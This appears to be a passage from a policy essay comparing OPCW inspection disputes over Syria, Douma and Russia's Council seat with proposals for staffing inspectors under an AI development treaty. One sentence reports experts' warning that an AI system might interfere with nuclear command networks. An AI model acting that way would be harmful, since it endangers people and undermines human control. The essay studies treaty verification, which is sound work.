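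From 2015, a joint team of the United Nations and the OPCW named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted to create the team and agreed to extend its work in 2016, after it blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks and Islamic State for using mustard gas. In late 2017, when the team was blaming Syria for a sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun, Russia vetoed another extension.

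Britain then asked the OPCW's members to give the secretariat the same task. They agreed at a special session in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, more than the two-thirds required. Russia objected that the convention gave the organisation no power to assign guilt and that only the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, could do so. It later voted against the budget that paid for the new team, which passed by 99 votes to 27.

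Russia's legal objection had some basis, since the convention does not explicitly require the secretariat to identify attackers. But it does require investigators to report any information that might reveal where a weapon came from, and it makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance. Supporters of the change could reasonably argue that members cannot review compliance without knowing who used the weapon.

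In April 2020 the new team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017. France called the conclusions "clear-cut" and urged the Council to act. In July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, with 29 votes in favor, one more than required. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend the country's voting rights.

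The members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The Assad government had fallen in December 2024. A state accusing Syria under a bilateral treaty could also have forgiven it, but could not have taken away its vote.

### The dispute over the Douma report

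The attack on Douma on 7 April 2018 killed about 43 people. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission's mandate did not include identifying the attackers. Russia and Syria maintained that rebels had staged the scene.

The engineering assessment that leaked two months later gave them support from inside the organisation. Inspector A had concluded that somebody had more likely placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Inspector B complained that managers had removed doubts about the chemical evidence from a draft interim report. If they did so to reach a conclusion Western governments wanted, the report would be a case of staff bias.

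In February 2020 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, answered that neither man had seen all the evidence. According to Arias, Inspector A had played only a minor supporting role and was not a member of the mission. Inspector B had left the organisation before the mission did most of its analysis. The mission had also consulted engineers and ballistics experts in three countries about the cylinders. Arias stood by the report and said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not back their views.

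In January 2023 the team responsible for naming attackers reported on Douma after a two-year investigation. It examined the theory that rebels had staged the attack, rejected it, and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

This second inquiry makes it unlikely that the main finding depended on a few managers' edits. But it came from the same organisation and Director-General, so it was less independent than an outside review would have been. The leak investigators had examined breaches of confidentiality, not the scientific argument. The OPCW could have answered its critics better by asking outside scientists to review the dissenting assessment and publishing their conclusions.

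### Russia's seat on the Executive Council

Russia had sat on the OPCW's Executive Council since the organization began work. In November 2023 it competed with Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine for three East European seats and came last, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). It received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed, as TASS reported in *Russia voted off OPCW Executive Council*.

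The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributed Russia's defeat to its aggression against Ukraine and its violations of the convention. Konstantin Kosachev, deputy speaker of the upper house of Russia's parliament, told TASS that the decision was "outrageous" and significantly weakened the convention.

Russia's support has since fallen further. In November 2026 Russia lost its fourth Executive Council election in a row, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to figures from Ukraine's foreign minister in Ukrinform's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї* (2026). Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council's seats, Теляшев reported for Russian state television in *Более трети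 мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (2026).

A bloc with more than a third of the Council's 41 seats would have at least 14 votes. With 14, it could block any decision that needs 28 votes, but it would need 14 more to pass one. It could also ensure that a challenge inspection of Russia went ahead, because at most 27 members would be left to vote against it. Russia could not have used its own seat to oppose the inspection, since an accused state may not vote.

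The convention's rules on seats give Russia a better argument. One of Eastern Europe's five seats should "as a rule" go to the country with the region's most significant chemical industry, and Russia's is the largest. The phrase allows exceptions, and the members evidently made one. Major members' seats are more secure at the IAEA, because its statute reserves places on the Board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Russia kept its Board seat after it invaded Ukraine.

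### Bias and unwelcome findings

Russia blames most of these defeats on Western bias, but bias can enter at different points. Staff bias would show in how inspectors handled evidence, such as which witnesses they interviewed or which doubts they left out. Inspector B's complaint is the most specific charge of this kind, and outside experts could check it against the drafts and laboratory results. It raises a fair question about how the OPCW treats dissent among its staff, but it does not show that the organisation invented a chemical attack.

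Bias in a governing body is much easier to find, because the rule against taking instructions binds only the staff. Delegates to the Council and the Board vote as their governments tell them. Members who voted against Russia in 2023 were judging its war as well as its record on chemical weapons, and they were not voting on any inspector's finding. A political vote can also follow an accurate report. The Western sponsors of the 2025 resolution had long opposed Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran still had not explained the uranium. Governments can also put pressure on the staff, as the dismissal of Bustani showed, so political bias among members may in time affect the inspectors' work.

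Some complaints of bias may only reflect dislike of the result. Russia rejected the 9M729 charge as firmly as it rejected the findings on Syria, although no international staff had worked on the missile case. Its rejection of an OPCW report is therefore weak evidence that the report was biased. An objection carries more weight if a government raises it before knowing the outcome. Russia opposed the OPCW's new power before the new team had investigated anything, but by then Russia had worked with the earlier joint team for two years and seen that team blame Syria.

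Russia still turns to the OPCW when it has an accusation of its own. It has sent the organisation about 40 notes in three years alleging that Ukraine used toxic chemicals, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). Tarabrin hopes that OPCW experts will visit Russia in 2027 to examine the claims, and says that some within the organisation oppose the trip because it could damage Ukraine's image as the innocent party. Ukraine has asked the OPCW to identify those responsible for Russia's use of chemicals at the front, Ukrinform reports. The two governments already accuse each other freely, so they presumably expect other countries to give more weight to an OPCW finding.

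## Staffing inspections by an international AI agency

The designers of an AI treaty would also have to choose between rival and international inspectors. No AI agency has inspectors yet, but since 2025 researchers have proposed several ways to staff one. The proposals differ partly because the inspectors would check different things.

### What AI inspectors would check

Chips are the easiest thing to inspect. An AI model gets its abilities from training, a long computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and check their serial numbers against a declared list, much as INF inspectors checked missiles against a declared total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible today, but warns that they are labour-intensive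 and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Counting chips does not show whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one, so a treaty may need to limit the training runs themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that is smarter than humans at all mental tasks.

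The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just below the limit would therefore be of little use for a banned run.

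Limits on computation weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, well inside the range that the draft allows with approval. The draft therefore also restricts research.

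Research is much harder to inspect than chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors would have to rely more on people and records, and the paper lists 28 possible methods, including resident auditors, interviews, AI programs that search a company's code for banned work, and search warrants from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent.

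Inspectors could also test what a finished model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this differs from nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges or measure isotopes without being as capable as what they inspect. Someone testing an advanced model may not know which abilities to look for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar contrast with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors took physical measurements that other experts could check. Researchers have no equivalent test to show in advance whether a model is dangerous.

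### What a host could lose

An INF inspector could not build a missile from the measurements of its canister, but an AI inspector who reads training code may understand a new method well enough to repeat it at home. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are riskier still, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training site, but it cannot stop them from remembering what they read.

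Chemical inspectors can also remember a production method, but their government would still need a factory to use it. AI methods and weights are easier to transfer, especially between countries that already have large data centres.

Many sites would also mix civil and military work. Daley points out that one cluster may serve a company's customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check a training run there, a monitor might ask how the chips are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Missile bases also held secrets unrelated to the treaty, but the host could close off buildings too small to hold a missile, whereas the work inside a computer cluster cannot be separated by size.

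Private companies own many of the secrets that an AI inspection could expose. When the United States opened a missile base, it risked its own information in return for access to Soviet bases. If it opened an AI laboratory, the company that owns the laboratory might lose its lead over a Chinese competitor, while much of the benefit would go to the public. The OPCW has a similar problem with chemical firms, but AI companies depend more on methods that an inspector could read on a screen.

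Inspectors might later work for a competitor of the company they inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits inspectors to seven years' service. An AI agency could ban former inspectors from joining AI companies for a few years, but recruiting would then be even harder. It could instead borrow experts paid by their governments, as UNSCOM did, but it would then face the same doubts about their loyalty that UNSCOM faced.

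Inspectors would also have to keep learning. The OPCW's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so an inspector who left a laboratory to join the agency might soon have outdated knowledge.

### American and Chinese inspectors inside laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes the most intrusive form of rival inspection. Under its plan for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees, examine the hardware and use AI programs to search the files for violations.

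The plan would not need new technology, because most AI companies already record their employees' computer activity and keep logs of their experiments. With access to these records, inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI programs may do research without human direction.

AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian officers who counted each other's warheads as a precedent. Those officers had much less access than the AI inspectors would have. INF and START inspectors never read a laboratory's correspondence, and those who counted warheads did not learn how the weapons worked. The missile treaties show only that rivals can admit each other's officers to secret places under rules that keep most of the secrets hidden.

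AI Frontiers does not specify who could reject an inspector, what inspectors could report home, or who would rule on a suspected violation. These omissions matter more for permanent inspectors with access to everything than for a team that spends 24 hours at a missile base.

### Whether AI secrets are already easy to steal

AI Frontiers argues that inspections would give away few additional trade secrets because states can already steal them easily. Employees of AI companies often change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on company message boards. A foreign government could also bribe or coerce an employee, break into the company's networks or plant spying equipment in its hardware.

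These weaknesses are plausible, but the commentary does not measure how much either country has stolen, and it gives more examples from American companies than from Chinese ones. If China could steal American secrets more easily than the reverse, China would lose more from equal access than the United States would.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This estimate doesn't show how well American companies keep their secrets, because the gap could exist either because they keep some or because Chinese companies learn them quickly but have fewer chips.

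Even successful spies would usually see less than inspectors. A spy has to choose what to steal and may get caught, as the Russian team beside the OPCW's headquarters did. Inspectors with lawful access could read new work every day and ask its authors to explain it. They would also learn how the laboratory protects its networks. AI Frontiers suggests that if one country withdrew from inspections, the other could disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks. Former inspectors would know where to aim those attacks. Coe and Vaynman say this kind of military advantage can make inspections unacceptable.

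If theft were easy enough, American spies would already know whether Chinese companies were cheating, and there would be less need for inspectors. AI Frontiers' argument is strongest if spies can steal useful methods but cannot tell whether they have found every banned project. That is quite possible, because a single stolen file may reveal a method, but proving compliance requires seeing the whole laboratory. The argument is therefore a reason to expect less harm from inspection, but not to expect the harm to be negligible.

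### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues creates an international technical body but gives the United States and China most of the power over it. The two countries form an Executive Council, which other states may join later. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Its decisions need consensus, so neither power could remove a Director-General alone, the way Washington's coalition removed Bustani. But either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

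Before any training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing. This applies in every member country, so a French company would need both an American and a Chinese signature. Either inspector can withhold approval or demand changes. A Chinese inspector could in principle delay an American company's permitted run to help a competitor, and the clause provides no appeal.

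American and Chinese auditors may also work full time in organisations that could be doing banned research. The two countries would interview researchers, and each researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires continuous monitoring of declared clusters by inspectors, cameras, sensors or devices on the chips. For sensitive sites, they suggest more automated methods and less physical access for foreigners. They expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and they acknowledge that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair.

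The draft departs most from the Chemical Weapons Convention in its challenge inspections, although these are modelled on the convention's. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it, and the accused state cannot vote. The draft requires its own Council to approve an inspection by consensus and has no rule excluding the accused state. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, China could apparently block the inspection with its own vote.

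If the Council did approve an inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, though no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The host and the requesting state would both have to approve the inspectors, who would come from lists that the technical body keeps. China could thus refuse both the inspection and the inspectors, which is more protection than a host had under INF, START or the OPCW's rules.

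Under the confidentiality clauses, challenge inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. But the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates that bears on compliance, without filtering it. If it inspected a Japanese company, both powers would get the results. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two governments would insist on checking compliance for themselves.

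Other countries would gain some influence. They could request challenge inspections and appoint a representative to the division that defines banned research, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions. But the Council alone would decide whether a country had broken the agreement, again by consensus. An accused superpower could therefore block a finding against itself, much as it could in the missile treaties' joint commissions.

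### Proposals for an international staff

Daley's jointly governed secretariat would see much less than inspectors of whole labs would. It would work mainly from records of chip use, which companies would have to keep in a form that shows any tampering. Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

Daley wants the system to separate proof of compliance from other information before the data reaches the staff, and to let the host check what the staff have collected, kept and disclosed. This would give the host more protection than a promise of secrecy. But Daley calls it a conjecture that such a system would work against a determined state. If the host restricts the data, its rival will have more doubts and ask for more access, which will increase the host's fear of spying.

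Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate for a worldwide treaty, with institutions modelled on the OPCW's. It would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies or make routine visits to the largest sites. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a state that has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would avoid the political problem that has kept the OPCW's challenge procedure unused, but negotiators would still have to decide who sets the triggers and who can change them.

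Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, with an international inspectorate to follow. Their advice fits the Alva Myrdal Centre's finding that bilateral treaties nearly always use rival inspectors, but that finding does not show that bilateral inspections lead to international ones. The INF and START inspections never became international, but in chemical disarmament Washington and Moscow first planned to inspect each other and then accepted inspection by the OPCW.

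A United Nations agency is another possibility. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Talks between Washington and Beijing would come first, and the agency would start work by 2028.

Newer work has focused on questions other than staffing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares technical ways to enforce an AI agreement but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Scher's 2026 paper treats the inspecting body's make-up as mainly a political matter and does not choose between the options. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could independently audit limits on the development of advanced AI.

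### Official positions in late 2026

Governments have not gone nearly as far. When the United States and China held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Joint inspections would need people on both sides who could discuss the same technical evidence.

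More than two years then passed without official talks, as Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither agreement gives anyone the right to inspect a laboratory.

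A channel could still be useful in a crisis that inspectors could not resolve in time. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that US and Chinese experts warned that an AI system might interfere with nuclear command networks and leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

At Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how this would work. Such a promise would be especially hard to inspect, because the evidence would be in military command systems.

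AI Frontiers reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called in July for the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the call. But *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the accord AI executives signed with Trump on 29 September leaves audits to company boards and gives no public authority a right to the audit reports. International inspectors would need access that the accord does not give even to American officials.

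On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Either rival or international inspectors could serve this principle.

### An illustration with 200 inspectors

This example uses invented numbers to show how refusals by nationality could affect an agency that relied on its own staff. The United States and China each reject inspectors who are nationals of the other or of the other's partners, and nobody may inspect their own country.

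| Inspectors from | Number | Available for American sites | Available for Chinese sites |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| US allies | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| States close to China | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Other countries | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 60 |

Only the 40 inspectors from other countries are acceptable to both powers. If China had ten sites with six posts each, the agency would need all 60 of the inspectors China accepts to fill them, and would have no one to cover for illness, leave or training. Adding one relief inspector for every two posts would raise the number to 90. Since China accepts 30 per cent of the staff, an agency with the same mix of nationalities would have to employ 300 people.

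Sending all 60 to China would also leave the American sites entirely to inspectors from US allies, whose reports Beijing would have little reason to trust. Washington might have similar doubts about the Chinese sites, where a third of the inspectors would come from states close to China. Each power's refusals would keep out possible spies but make inspections of its own sites less convincing to the other power.

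The 60 American and Chinese inspectors could not work in either country. They might be among the agency's best, because the leading AI companies are in those two countries. The agency could send them to inspect sites in other countries or have them analyse records at headquarters, though each power might object to the other's nationals handling its files.

A limit on refusals would make a large difference. If each power could reject only ten people without giving a reason, and the agency also excluded the host's 30 nationals, 160 inspectors would be available for each country. China would have to admit 20 Americans even if it used all ten refusals on Americans. China already accepts international inspectors at civil nuclear and chemical sites, so it might reject fewer people than the example assumes. It could be stricter about AI laboratories, where an inspector could learn more.

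### National lists on the START model

National lists would avoid the shortage of acceptable neutral inspectors. With one relief inspector for every two posts, the United States would supply 90 people to inspect the same ten Chinese sites. If there were ten similar American sites, China would supply another 90. Both governments could recruit from their own AI industries and pay more than an international agency could.

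START's rules on refusal might not suit whole-lab inspectors, however. These inspectors would be there every day, like START's resident monitors, so governments would probably demand the same wide right to refuse them. The inspectors would also sit among the engineers, whereas the American residents at Votkinsk mostly watched a factory gate.

The U.S. and Chinese governments would each learn whatever their own inspectors saw and decide for themselves whether the other had cheated. Third countries would depend on what the two governments chose to share, and would have no protection if they quietly agreed to ignore a limit that both found inconvenient.

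### Mixed designs

An AI treaty could combine the two kinds of inspectors in several ways. The rules below are possible choices, since no government has agreed to any of these designs:

| Design | Who can reject inspectors | Who learns what | Who decides on a violation | What third countries get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired national teams under an agency chair | Host, for stated reasons; both powers must accept the chair | Both powers see the evidence, and the agency keeps a record | Agency's governing body, using the team's report | The chair's report and a vote |
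| Rival teams at the most secret sites, agency staff elsewhere | Host, on narrow grounds for rivals and wider ones for agency staff | The rival learns about secret sites, and the agency about the rest | The two powers for secret sites, the governing body for others | Reports on ordinary sites only |
| Automated records, with visits for anomalies | Host, within a limit on refusals | The agency sees selected records, and more during a visit | Agreed triggers start a visit, and the governing body judges the result | Summary reports and a vote |

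In a paired team, an American and a Chinese inspector would examine the same evidence, and an agency official would lead the visit and write the report. If the inspectors disagreed, the official could record both views. Each power would have its own witness, and other countries would have a report that neither power had written alone. The test-ban negotiators considered similar teams in the early 1960s but could not agree on how many places each side should have on them.

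Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either inspector could block the work. The treaty would have to prevent this. A chair could have the final say on practical questions, or approval could become automatic after a few days unless an inspector gave evidence of a violation.

Paired teams would not much reduce the number of officials the agency needs. If each power had ten sites, and every site had two Americans, two Chinese and two agency officials, the agency would need 40 officials acceptable to both powers. That is the same number as in the earlier example, so the agency would again have no relief staff. The host's own nationals would also serve on the teams, which breaks the rule against inspecting one's own country. The rival would still learn the laboratory's secrets, so this design helps more with disputed findings than with espionage.

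The second design would limit the most dangerous secrets to fewer countries, though one of them would be the host's most likely enemy. AI has no equivalent of the NPT rule that keeps warhead designs from international staff, but a similar concern could arise if inspectors might see the weights of a model that can help design weapons.

If rival teams took over three of China's ten sites, the agency would have to fill only 42 posts at the other seven, leaving 18 of its 60 acceptable inspectors in reserve. Deciding which sites are secret would be difficult, because one cluster may do both commercial and military work. A government might classify a site as secret to keep the agency out, and other countries would then learn nothing about the places where a banned project is perhaps most likely.

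The agency would need the fewest inspectors if it relied on automated records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The equipment would turn the data into timestamped hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. If inspectors later asked about a period, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the stored hashes. The agency could check for undeclared work without keeping a readable copy of the traffic.

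A match alone would not show that the work was legal. Someone would still have to examine what the operator had declared, and the method would not find data centres unknown to the agency. The host and the inspectors would also have to agree on who builds the recording equipment, a problem that Russia, the United States and the IAEA never fully solved for information barriers.

The agency might need far fewer staff. The 60 inspectors acceptable to China could form six teams of ten. If each visit took a team a month, including preparation and the report, the teams could make 72 visits a year, far more than the 20 challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues would allow in one country. The agency could send its best specialists to the most suspicious sites, as long as China had not rejected them.

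The host would reveal more during a visit than in an ordinary week, so a rival might raise doubts about harmless activity to provoke visits. The visits would also have to come quickly. Daley warns that if monitors detect a banned run only after the company has trained and copied the model, they are too late to prevent the violation.
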